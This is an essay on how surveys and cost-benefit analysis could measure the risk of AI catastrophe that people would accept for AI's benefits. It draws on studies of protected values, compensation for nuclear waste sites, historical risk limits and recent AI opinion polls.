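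Suppose Carla and Dev each face a 2% risk of an AI catastrophe, and each would give up all of AI's benefits to remove it. Their answers differ only when an interviewer asks what benefits they would need before taking on the same risk. Carla wants ten times her present income, while Dev says no benefits would be enough.

The difficulty is smaller if people name a risk instead of an amount of benefit. Dev can then answer 0% to both the give-up question and the take-on question, and a researcher can at least include a zero in an average. But 0% is ambiguous, because some people who give it would accept a one-in-a-million risk and have rounded down.

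### Why people refuse

A person can sensibly refuse a trade because the risk is too large, as with the 1-in-7 limit in the worked example. That person would still accept a small enough risk.

Other people think the trade itself is wrong. Psychologists call a value *protected* when people hold that no benefit could justify sacrificing any of it. Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed in *Protected Values* that these values are rules about what people may do rather than judgments about how bad the results would be. People who refused to trade also tended to think the amount of harm didn't matter, to get angry about the choice, and to deny that anyone really had to make it.

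The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term *taboo trade-off* for exchanging something sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. On this view, risking extinction for higher incomes is a taboo trade-off, but risking it for a cure for cancer puts lives on both sides.

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked 49 people to imagine being officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from rare stomach aches to the extinction of several wild species. Participants refused absolutely in 30% of cases when the benefit was cheaper wheat and higher profits for American farmers, and in 19% when the wheat would halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries.

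Moral rules should produce more refusals on the take-on question than on the give-up question. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) found that people with protected values object especially strongly to harmful acts, as opposed to harmful failures to act. Some people would refuse to destroy a forest for an economic gain but would destroy it to prevent a loss. Introducing a dangerous AI system to get new benefits is an act in pursuit of a gain. Leaving an existing system alone requires no new act, and shutting it down would mean losing its benefits. So a person might refuse to take on a 1% risk but tolerate the same risk from an existing system, because her rule applies only to the first case.

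Refusals to trade at any price are often less absolute than they sound. In the wheat experiment, people who had refused absolutely still approved the wheat 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, and 7.5% of the time when the chance of harm was 1 in 10. Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held", though they acknowledge that people may treat a tiny probability as zero. Arguments had less effect than small probabilities. In an earlier experiment, 50 students changed only about a tenth of their absolute answers after trying to think of benefits that would justify what they had ruled out.

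A *protest answer* is an objection to the terms of the trade and gives little information about how much the respondent values safety. Someone might accept a 1% risk in principle but refuse to let a company impose it for profit. They may expect that naming any figure would help the company impose the risk.

Respondents may also disbelieve the probability they are given. If an interviewer says the risk is 1% and a woman thinks it is 10%, she will refuse even if her break-even risk is 7.7%. Slovic, Layman and Flynn report in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste* that most technical experts believed nuclear waste would be safe deep underground, that the public did not, and that many officials attributed the opposition to irrationality and ignorance. It would be harder to say that about people who distrust a figure for AI risk, since experts' own estimates range from about 1% to near certainty.

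A researcher could separate these reasons by asking people who refuse a second question, with one feature of the trade changed:

| Reason for refusing | Follow-up question | Answer that suggests this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the value of consumption | Would you accept a one-in-a-million risk for the same benefits? | Yes |
| Moral rule | Suppose an asteroid poses the same risk, and the world can either deflect it or have these benefits. Which would you choose? | The benefits |
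| Protest | Would you accept the risk if a public vote approved it and everyone shared the benefits equally? | Yes |
| Distrust of the probability | What do you think the risk really is, and would you accept it if you were sure the stated figure was right? | A much higher figure, and yes |

People with a moral rule sometimes make exceptions when the risk is tiny, so the one-in-a-million question isn't enough by itself. The asteroid question helps because nobody creates that risk. Someone who would deflect the asteroid and refuse the AI risk probably cares about the outcome, whatever its cause. Some people will have more than one reason, so a survey should put all four questions to everyone who refuses.

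### When an offer of money lowers support

Offering payment can make people refuse something they would otherwise accept. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, then asked the same people again with an offer of compensation. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), support fell from 50.8% to 24.6% in a survey of 305 residents, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another of 206. The offers went as high as $8,700 per person, but their size made no difference.

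Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain this as *motivation crowding-out*, in which payment displaces other motives, such as a sense of civic duty. A resident who would host the site for the good of the country may not want to do it for money.

In the larger survey, at least 80 people would have accepted the site for nothing but refused it when it came with thousands of dollars. This is a problem for the concept of WTA itself. Their WTA was zero, but a researcher who had asked only about the paid version would have concluded that they wanted more than the amount offered.

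Because the Swiss study questioned the same people twice, the offer of money may have made them suspect that the site was more dangerous than they had thought. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning German households to different offers. About 6,600 people said how they would vote on a new overhead power line nearby. Some received no offer. The others were offered €100, €250 or €500 a year per household, to be paid to the community, for conservation, or to the household itself.

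Support was 66.8% with no offer, 65.5% with a community payment and 62.6% with a household payment. Neither payment raised support, and only the household payment caused a statistically significant drop, of about four percentage points. That drop is much smaller than the Swiss one and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded city residents.

Simora and colleagues also asked people who voted no after an offer of money why they had done so, allowing more than one reason. Only 10% said the money was too little, while 37% had taken the offer as a warning sign and 54% put an unspoiled landscape ahead of money. If people treat large benefits as a sign of danger, respondents to a survey about AI might accept no more risk for a tenfold rise in income than for a doubling, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that they were close to a ceiling on wellbeing.

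Payment does not always backfire. *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized experiment in which the prospect of a nearby waste repository made people less supportive of nuclear power. Economic incentives reduced the tendency to want the energy but not the waste. Together, these studies suggest that the Swiss result is real but unusually large.

The type of facility may explain some of the disagreement. Kunreuther and Easterling (1996), in *The role of compensation in siting hazardous facilities*, concluded that compensation can win acceptance for landfills and prisons but has serious limits for nuclear waste, which people see as especially risky or of doubtful legitimacy. One example is Nevada, where the federal government wanted to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward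 Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 residents and found that offers of up to $5,000 a year did not significantly reduce opposition. Residents' views depended more on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to manage the site safely.

Opposition was still strong twelve years later. EHS Today's *Nevadans Want State to Continue Fight against Nuclear Repository* (2002) reported that 65% of 404 residents wanted the state to keep fighting the project, while 31% wanted it to make a deal. (The survey was for a state agency, and the state was already fighting the project.)

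An AI catastrophe resembles nuclear waste much more than it resembles a landfill. It would affect future generations, whom nobody can compensate, and the public has to rely on developers and governments for estimates of the risk. Kunreuther and Easterling recommend setting safety standards first and then inviting communities to volunteer to host a facility in return for compensation. They also suggest independent inspections and letting the community shut the facility down, though they warn that even this may not be enough. Inspecting AI developers could reassure people who distrust the stated risk, and letting the public halt development might satisfy some protesters. Neither would change the mind of someone who thinks the trade is wrong. The power to shut AI down would also be of little use against a catastrophe that came without warning.

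### How refusals change the average

Suppose ten people answer the take-on question. Three would accept no risk, and the other seven would accept at most 1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. A government wants to turn these answers into a single limit for society.

| How the government sets the limit | Limit | People who would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten answers | 4% | 3 |
| Median of all ten answers | 1% | 7 |
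| Mean without the refusals | 5.7% | 2 |
| Median without the refusals | 2% | 4 |
| Highest risk that everyone accepts | 0% | 10 |

Half of the 4% mean comes from the one person who would accept a 20% risk. If she said 60% instead, the mean would double to 8%, but the median would still be 1%. The median is also politically meaningful because a majority would accept any risk up to that level.

Dropping the refusals doubles the median and produces a limit that most of the ten people would reject. A researcher who drops them assumes that the three people who refused would otherwise have answered like the other seven. That assumption might be reasonable for someone who misunderstood the question, but it is hard to defend for someone who understood it and answered by a moral rule.

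Asking refusers follow-up questions allows better treatment of their answers. Suppose two of the three refusers were protesting and would accept a 1% risk under a fairer process. Replacing their zeros with 1% gives a mean of 4.2% and leaves the median at 1%, while dropping their answers gives a mean of 5% and a median of 1.5%. The figures with replaced answers describe what people would accept under the fairer process, so a government that kept the old process could not rely on them.

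Refusals have a much greater effect when researchers fix the risk and ask how much benefit people would need. Three of the ten would then demand an infinite amount, which makes the mean infinite. Baron and Leshner point out that a single such answer is enough. The median stays finite as long as fewer than half refuse. Most shoppers in the household-chemicals study refused, so the median there was not finite. When researchers instead ask what risk people would accept, a refusal counts as zero. If the person who would accept 2% refused, the mean would fall only from 4% to 3.8%.

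Researchers can avoid averages by asking a yes-or-no question. If an interviewer asked the ten people whether they would accept a 2% risk, four would say yes. But a "no" from someone who would never accept any risk looks the same as a "no" from someone who would accept 1.9%. The format also affects real answers. *Beyond the single binary choice format for eliciting willingness to accept* (Fanghella, Fezzi and colleagues, 2025) found that asking people to name an amount of compensation for wind farms gave different results from asking a single yes-or-no question.

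### Compton's limit of three in a million

Experts have sometimes set a limit on acceptable risk for everyone. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation in which Arthur Compton, a physicist who led one of the project's laboratories, said he would have stopped if the chance had proved higher than about three in a million. According to Buck, the calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued.

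Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, rejected this account in 1976, saying there had never been any such probability because ignition was "simply impossible". AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* concludes that Compton probably did set the limit, since he never disputed Buck's article in the three years before he died. His silence is weak evidence, because people often leave errors in the press uncorrected. Bethe disputed the calculated risk, and Compton could have named a limit even if the true risk was zero. But if Buck misunderstood the calculation, she may have misunderstood the limit too.

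If Buck's account is accurate, Compton was deciding whether to take on a risk in return for victory in the war. He was prepared to accept a very small risk, much like the people in the wheat experiment. But he also told Buck it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", which sounds like an absolute refusal.

Three in a million is probably too low to be Compton's break-even risk. The world had about 2.3 billion people, so that risk meant about 7,000 deaths on average. If he was indifferent at that level of risk and cared only about people then alive, he valued the bomb at no more than about 7,000 lives. He surely thought defeating the Nazis was worth more than that. Either he gave great weight to future generations, or the figure was a rough safety margin.

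Other scientists have named very different limits. Before a new particle collider opened in 2000, one group of physicists called a 2-in-100-million bound on the risk of destroying the Earth "safe and stringent". The physicist Adrian Kent replied that this amounted to 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. He proposed a limit of one in a quadrillion per year, even without counting future generations. For AI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that his limit might be as high as 2%, more than 6,000 times Compton's figure, if humanity would learn the answers to its greatest questions.

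Kent also argued that experts with no stake in an experiment should help decide, well in advance, how much risk is acceptable. Compton helped run the project whose risk he was judging, and the public did not learn of that risk until years later. In the ten-person example, if one person made the decision, the limit could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on who was in charge.

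## What surveys about AI have asked and found

Most Americans tell pollsters that they would put safety ahead of faster AI development, but no representative poll appears to have measured how much risk they would accept for AI's benefits. Pollsters rarely state the probability of a catastrophe, and they often describe what people would give up for safety in vague terms, such as speed or the national lead. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some people to be asked what benefits they would give up to avoid a risk of AI catastrophe, and others to be asked what benefits they would need to take on the same risk. So nobody knows how large the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay is for AI, although a survey of ordinary size could measure it.

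### When safety is free

The largest majorities come from questions that don't require respondents to give anything up for safety. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Someone who would accept a 20% risk of catastrophe for AI's benefits could hold both views, since they would lose nothing by agreeing.

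Questions about pace have the same weakness. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Some of the 64% may have been thinking of jobs rather than catastrophe, since eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority.

### Giving up speed, benefits or the lead

Other polls have presented AI safety as a trade-off. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a Gallup survey that asked people to choose between keeping safety rules and developing AI faster. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, in which the United States might lose its lead if it adopted stricter rules. In September 2026, Public First asked 2,064 adults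 on behalf of *Politico* whether to pause AI or continue for its benefits, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the answers. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording of the off-switch poll, also includes two questions that involve a sacrifice.

| What people give up for safety | Decisive words | Chose safety | Chose AI | Reported by |
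|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | 80% | 9% | Vigers and Lall |
| A government focus on speed | "helping American companies develop AI quickly" | 69% | 19% | AI Policy Institute |
| AI more powerful than today's, for now | "illegal for the time being" | 63% | 17% | AI Policy Institute |
| The benefits of more advanced AI | AI is "good enough" | 48% | 31% | The Express Tribune |
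| The American lead | "potentially ceding the lead in AI to China" | A majority | A minority | Swartz |

People seem more willing to accept slower AI development than to give up AI's benefits, though the polls differ too much in sample and date to compare precisely. Respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another poll from September 2026, wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

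Developing AI more slowly sacrifices little of its benefit. In the worked example where AI doubles consumption, a delay that loses 3% of the benefits is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.23 percentage points. Almost anyone who takes the risk seriously should accept that trade, so the 80% in Gallup's survey includes people with very different break-even risks. Gallup also did not specify which rules it meant, and 97% of its respondents thought AI safety should be subject to some rules.

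The *Politico* question about benefits is closer to a real trade, but it is unclear which kind. People who call AI "good enough" would keep the chatbots they already have and lose only future improvements. If a respondent compares the outcome with what she has today, continuing would bring her both more benefits and more risk, so she is answering a take-on question. If she thinks of the improvements as already on their way, a pause would take them from her, so she is answering a give-up question. If she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, her break-even risk would be 3.8% on the first reading and 15.4% on the second.

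The same poll asked people to describe the size of the risk in words. About 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who were almost certain of it. Since only 48% chose a pause, at least 15% of the sample saw a moderate or greater risk and did not choose one. These people may not have high break-even risks, because "moderate" may mean 1% to one person and 30% to another, and 21% of the sample chose neither a pause nor continued development.

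Political differences are larger over whether to accept AI's risk for its benefits than over the risk itself. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 40% of Trump voters and 28% of Harris voters wanted to keep building AI for its benefits, though equal shares of the two groups were almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity. This may be because Trump voters value the benefits more or trust a pause less.

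### Whether there is a lead to lose

Change Research asked voters whether they would risk the national lead, but many Americans don't think their country has one. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 36% of Americans who use AI chatbots say China is more advanced in AI, and 16% say the United States is. Among those who don't use chatbots, the figures are 36% and 9%. People who think China is already ahead give up nothing by agreeing to let it lead. To them, looser rules would mean taking on risk to gain a lead, while to people who think America is ahead, stricter rules would mean losing one.

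Most of Pew's respondents thought it at least somewhat important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, and 79% of Gallup's wanted their country to have more advanced AI than others. In an earlier Change Research poll, from March 2025, majorities wanted to maintain America's lead and also wanted stricter rules, even if American companies became less competitive. Because majorities want both, forcing respondents to choose is more informative than asking about either alone. But the choice still doesn't show how much they would give up, because a respondent may picture anything from falling a few months behind to losing a war.

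Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people act in a race rather than asking them about one. They paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

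Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. A separate measure of people's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The other player's choices mattered most. In the fullest versions of the analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice nearly doubled if the opponent had just made one.

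Players who fell behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers looked for the effect only after their original predictions had failed. It applied when both players had just chosen Safe, and it was statistically significant in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The same estimates imply that being behind did not increase Unsafe choices among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

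If the effect is real, a rival's position can act as a reference point, and someone who feels behind may accept a risk she would refuse if she were level with the rival. That would matter for polls that mention China. But the players were risking only their own winnings, so the experiment is little evidence of how they would treat a danger to everyone. The lack of any difference between 60% and 90% should also concern survey researchers, since a question about break-even risk is useful only if people take the percentages into account.

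### Benefits and risks rated separately

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. The pollsters asked about benefits and risks one at a time. They covered "Expert-level" AI, which would match skilled humans at a wide range of tasks, and "Superhuman" AI, which would far exceed them. For Expert-level AI, 83% of respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop it, and 64% called the danger of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways a good reason not to.

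At least 47% of the sample must be in both groups. Nobody asked these respondents which reason was stronger, so their answers are consistent with any break-even risk.

For Superhuman AI, 58% thought that ending disease, aging and death was a good reason to develop it, and 66% thought that potential human extinction was a good reason not to. But 23% rated extinction as a *bad* reason not to develop it. Some of them may have meant that extinction is too unlikely to worry about. Others probably misread the scale, because they had to work out what a "bad reason not to develop" would be. The share who called extinction a good reason not to develop it ranged from 79% among people who knew most about current AI to 48% among those who knew least, which would also fit some confusion about the question.

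On whole policies, just under two-thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety, and 30% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The pollsters gave no probability of catastrophe, so some of that 30% may have assumed a high one, and their answer may not mean they would reject even a small risk in exchange for large benefits.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking the question from both sides in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2025, they gave 2,519 American adults a series of statements, including one that it is wrong to create AI and one that it is irresponsible not to.

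| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence" | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |
| "Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible to not create artificial intelligence" | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |

More people thought it irresponsible to go without AI than thought it wrong to create it. At least 38% agreed with neither statement, so a large part of the public sees no moral duty either to create AI or to avoid creating it. Only 7.1% of the sample strongly agreed that creating AI is wrong, which gives a rough idea of how many people might refuse it whatever it offered.

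These answers are poor evidence of how people view catastrophe risk, because neither statement mentions any risk. Respondents had also just read a description of AI that included self-driving cars and apps that recommend music. The two statements are also not directly comparable, because one sets the benefits aside and the other relies on them. A comparable pair would hold the benefits and the risk fixed and change only whether the world was about to get AI or lose it.

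### How much the question changes the answer

In 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months on certain large AI systems. Two organizations then tested whether support for a pause depended on how the question was worded. YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 Americans to three versions. It gave the first group no arguments, told the second about the letter and its signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", and told the third all this and the critics' view that the research could bring enormous benefits. Later that month, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 2,444 people a more neutral version, attributing the letter to "some" technology leaders and adding that others disagreed.

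| Version | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, letter only | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, letter and critics | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, both views | 51% | 25% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least for the versions it tried. But only about 333 people saw each version, so YouGov could easily have missed a difference of less than about seven percentage points. The same letter-only question had drawn 69% support in a much larger YouGov poll a few days earlier, when the letter was fresher news. People in that poll had first answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence. Support for the letter-only question differed more between the two polls than it did between the versions with and without the benefits.

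Rethink Priorities may have found lower support because of its question wording, or because 20% of people took a neutral position. Its respondents were more optimistic than the calls for a pause might suggest, since 48% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected the reverse. Those who clearly expected more good were especially likely to oppose a pause.

Support for a policy can depend much more on the alternative offered than on the arguments. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, respondents preferred a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the same ban by 66% to 21%. Support for banning local data centers likewise fell from 57% to 38% when the data centers came with rules on AI.

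The two results are consistent, because a ban removes a lot of risk compared with no regulation but much less compared with strict standards, so it is worth a smaller sacrifice in the second case. The institute sensibly reads the first result as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition. A newspaper could still report support for the same ban as either 63% or 21%, depending on which comparison it cited.

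The institute also reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight "framings". This range could reflect differences between the proposals rather than their wording, since they included both national-security testing and mandatory standards for the most advanced models. To isolate the effect of a starting point, a researcher has to change only the starting point.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, varied policies more systematically in a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries. Participants chose between proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favored either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random so they could measure how much each one affected people's choices, separately from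 the others.

Proposals that favored safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference held for AI used at work, in policing and in war. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and was not statistically significant in China.

The 12-point difference is much smaller than Gallup's 80% to 9%, partly because both proposals had the same aim in many of Lundgren and Tallberg's pairs. If they drew the proposals independently, safety won roughly 60% of the pairs in which the aims differed. The rest of the gap is probably due to the question, since choosing innovation in Gallup's survey meant agreeing to cut safety rules, while every proposal in the conjoint experiment was a form of regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg's method would suit AI catastrophe well if the proposals stated a risk and benefits,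 but theirs stated neither.

### What people would want for giving up AI they already use

In 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported an experiment in which American users of generative AI chose between keeping it and being paid to give it up for a month. On average, they wanted about $98 to give it up for a month, which comes to $97 billion a year across an estimated 82 million users.

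This figure measures WTA for benefits, and the WTP would probably be lower. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked some Facebook users how much they would pay for a month of access and others how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month. In his pilot survey, the median answers were $1 and $59, and the averages were about $7 and $75. Sunstein suspected that many people who would pay nothing were objecting to being charged for something that had always been free. The gap is still a reason to expect people to value AI's benefits much more when they stand to lose them.

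A user who would want $98 a month to give up her AI services would want $1,176 a year. If her value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million, then by a rough calculation she should give them up to escape any yearly risk of death above about 0.012%, or 1 in 8,500. If she instead valued them at what she would pay to get them, and that was a tenth as much, as with the Facebook averages, the threshold would be 1 in 85,000. Asking whether she would give up AI to escape a risk encourages the first valuation, while asking whether she would take on the same risk to get AI encourages the second.

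The 1-in-8,500 figure is only an illustration. It leaves out cures and faster growth, which make up most of the benefits in the AI future, and it counts only her own death. The $98 may also be too high for a policy that applies to everyone, because someone who gives up AI while her colleagues keep it may fall behind them.

The evidence on break-even risks for advanced AI itself is much thinner. In an informal poll on an internet forum popular with people who worry about AI, readers gave the lowest probability of "doom" at which developing human-level AI would be unacceptable, and the median was 1%. But only five to seven people answered, all by choice, and they disagreed about what counted as doom. One put the limit at 80%, while another objected that accepting even a small chance was monstrous. The poll shows that people can answer such a question, but it can't be used to estimate how the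 public would answer.

### A survey that could measure the gap

A better survey would begin by describing the same two futures to everyone. The plain future and the AI future introduced earlier would do. The researcher would then randomly assign each person a starting point:

In the give-up version, the world is on course for the AI future but can still switch to the plain future at no cost. In the take-on version, the world is on course for the plain future but can still switch to the AI future at no cost. Both versions end with the same question: "Suppose the AI future carries a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Which future should the world choose?"

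If the person chooses the AI future, the risk rises to 5%, then 10%, 20% and 40%, until she switches. If she chooses the plain future, the risk falls to 1%, 0.1% and so on. Someone who picks the AI future at 5% and the plain future at 10% has a break-even risk between the two. Because the first figure shown could influence later answers, some people should start at 0.5% and others at 10%.

The words "at no cost" are meant to rule out one sensible reason for different answers, which is that turning back from AI might be expensive. In both versions, the world makes the choice, so neither group has to imagine being personally responsible for the danger. Even so, switching to AI may feel more like an act than staying with it does. A third group could therefore read about the two futures without being told which one the world is heading for. The gap between the first two groups would come mainly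 from reluctance to take on AI if the third group's answers matched the give-up group's, and mainly from reluctance to part with AI if they matched the take-on group's.

The hardest part would be making the starting points believable. Respondents know that companies are building more powerful AI, and many would ignore an instruction to imagine otherwise. The take-on version could say that the major powers have signed a treaty to stop at today's systems, and the give-up version could say that talks on such a treaty have failed. The researcher should then ask respondents which future they had thought of as normal. If the story didn't shift their reference point, there would be no gap between the two versions, even among respondents who hate losses.

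The survey also needs to check that the percentages mean something to people. One way is to tell a random half of each group that AI would multiply incomes by ten instead of doubling them, which raises the break-even risk in the worked example from 7.7% to 13%. If the larger benefits made no difference to the answers, people might be expressing a general attitude to AI, or they might already be close to a ceiling on wellbeing. The survey should also ask everyone what they think the real risk is, and ask anyone who refuses even the smallest risk the other follow-up questions for refusals.

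None of this requires an unusually large sample. Suppose people's break-even risks vary so widely that a typical person is a factor of ten above or below the middle. The number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap is then:

| True ratio between the two answers | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 4 (losses count double) | About 45 |
| 1.9 (the ratio for healthcare) | About 200 |
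| 1.3 | About 1,200 |

The spread is a guess, and the calculation uses logarithms, so it can't include people who answer 0%. A researcher would want several times as many people to allow for refusals and careless answers. But a poll the size of *Politico*'s, with 2,064 adults, should be large enough to detect any gap that matters much for policy.

### Reversing the starting point

After the first question, each person should answer the other version. This is based on the *reversal test*, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006. If someone thinks a change in one direction would be bad, she should also consider a change in the opposite direction. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why the present position is the best one. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias, a preference for the current state just because it is current.

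In the AI survey, the test compares a person's two break-even risks. The table shows what four people would choose at a 5% risk.

| Take-on answer | Give-up answer | Choice at a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | The AI future from either starting point |
| 1% | 10% | Whichever future the world is on course for |
| 10% | 1% | Whichever future the world is not on course for |
| 0% | 0% | The plain future from either starting point |

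Only the second person shows the status quo bias that Bostrom and Ord described. She ranks the AI future below the plain one when the world is about to enter it, and above the plain one when the world is about to leave it. The last person refuses every risk but passes the test, because she ranks the two futures the same way each time, so her refusal need not come from any attachment to the status quo.

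A person who fails the test isn't necessarily mistaken. She might think it wrong to impose a danger on people who haven't agreed to it, but believe that people who already live with the danger have in some sense accepted it. Her reason concerns consent rather than outcomes, and researchers can test it by telling respondents that the public voted for the world's current course. Other reasons, such as the difficulty of restarting AI after a ban, would conflict with the instructions, under which the world can switch without difficulty or loss.

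Bostrom and Ord also described a *double reversal test*, in which an event outside anyone's control first changes the status quo. Suppose a solar storm destroys every advanced AI system, ending both the benefits and the risk. People adapt to life without AI, and ten years later engineers offer to rebuild it exactly as it was. A person who would have refused to give up AI before the storm, despite a 5% risk of catastrophe, should want it back. If she would rather stay without it, her earlier refusal probably had more to do with what she was used to than with the benefits.

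The first answers are the best measure of the gap between groups, because people's second answers may be influenced by their first, as may have happened in the healthcare studies. The second answers let the interviewer show people both of their figures, point out any conflict and ask whether they would like to change either one. If most of those who settle on a single risk move toward their take-on answer, that would suggest they regard their tolerance of AI's existing risk as a habit. If most move toward their give-up answer, that would suggest they regard their fear of new risk as excessive. Some would no doubt pick a number in the middle just to look consistent, so it would be worth asking them again a few weeks later.

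## Choosing between the two measures in cost-benefit analysis

A government that weighs the costs and benefits of a policy has to put one value on each effect, so if WTP and WTA differ, it must choose between them. When the gap is large, the choice can decide whether a safety rule goes ahead. Economists disagree about whether to base the choice on people's legal rights or on what people regard as normal, and a third group would use WTP in nearly every case. Most official guidance favors WTP, largely because it is easier to measure.

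### When the gainers and losers are different people

Hardly any policy makes everyone better off. Around 1940, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed two ways to judge a policy that helps some people and harms others. A policy passes the Kaldor test if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. It passes the Hicks test if the losers could not pay the gainers enough to give up the policy. Neither test requires anyone to pay. Kaldor considered it a political question whether the losers should get compensation.

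Suppose a chemical company wants to switch to a cheaper process. The switch would raise its profits by $1 million a year but slightly increase the risk of illness for 1,000 people who live nearby. Each resident would pay at most $500 a year to stop the switch and would want at least $2,500 a year to put up with it. (That ratio of 5 is about the average that Tunçel and Hammitt found for health and safety.)

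The residents would need $2.5 million in compensation, which is more than the company would gain, so the switch fails the Kaldor test. But they could raise only $500,000 to stop it, which is less than the company would want for giving it up, so the switch passes the Hicks test. The two tests disagree whenever the extra profit is between $500,000 and $2.5 million:

| Company's extra profit | Kaldor test (uses residents' WTA, $2.5 million) | Hicks test (uses residents' WTP, $500,000) |
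|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | Fails | Fails |
| $1 million | Fails | Passes |
| $3 million | Passes | Passes |

Now suppose the company already uses the process and the government is considering a ban. The residents could pay the company only $500,000 for a ban that would cost it $1 million, so the ban fails the Kaldor test. If they would want $2,500 each to go without the ban, the company can't afford to pay them that much, so the ban passes the Hicks test. A government using the Kaldor test would change nothing in either case, while one using the Hicks test would allow the process, then ban it, then allow it again.

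Economists call this kind of contradiction a Scitovsky reversal, after Tibor Scitovsky, who described it in 1941. *Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice* (2021) explains that adding up compensating or equivalent variations across people can rank each of two outcomes above the other. This is one reason economists who study taxes and public spending often compare estimates of total wellbeing instead. To do that, they have to decide how much each person's wellbeing should count, which is the kind of ethical judgment Kaldor wanted to leave to politics.

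In this example, only the residents have a gap between WTP and WTA, because the company's gain is money. If the gainers were patients getting a new medicine, they might also want five times as much to give it up as they would pay to get it. The Kaldor test would then compare the patients' WTP with the residents' WTA, and the Hicks test would compare the patients' WTA with the residents' WTP. The two gaps multiply, so the tests would give different results if the patients' total WTP were between $100,000 and $2.5 million, a 25-fold range.

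### Following legal rights

Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson, in a 1989 book on surveys about public goods, and Myrick Freeman, in a textbook on environmental valuation, choose between the measures according to who holds the entitlement. For the chemical company, that means using the residents' WTA if they have a right to their present air, and the residents' WTP if the company has a right to use the process. In *Asking Willingness-to-Accept Questions in Stated Preference Surveys*, Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith (2016) likewise consider WTA questions the most natural when a change harms people who have some right to their original position.

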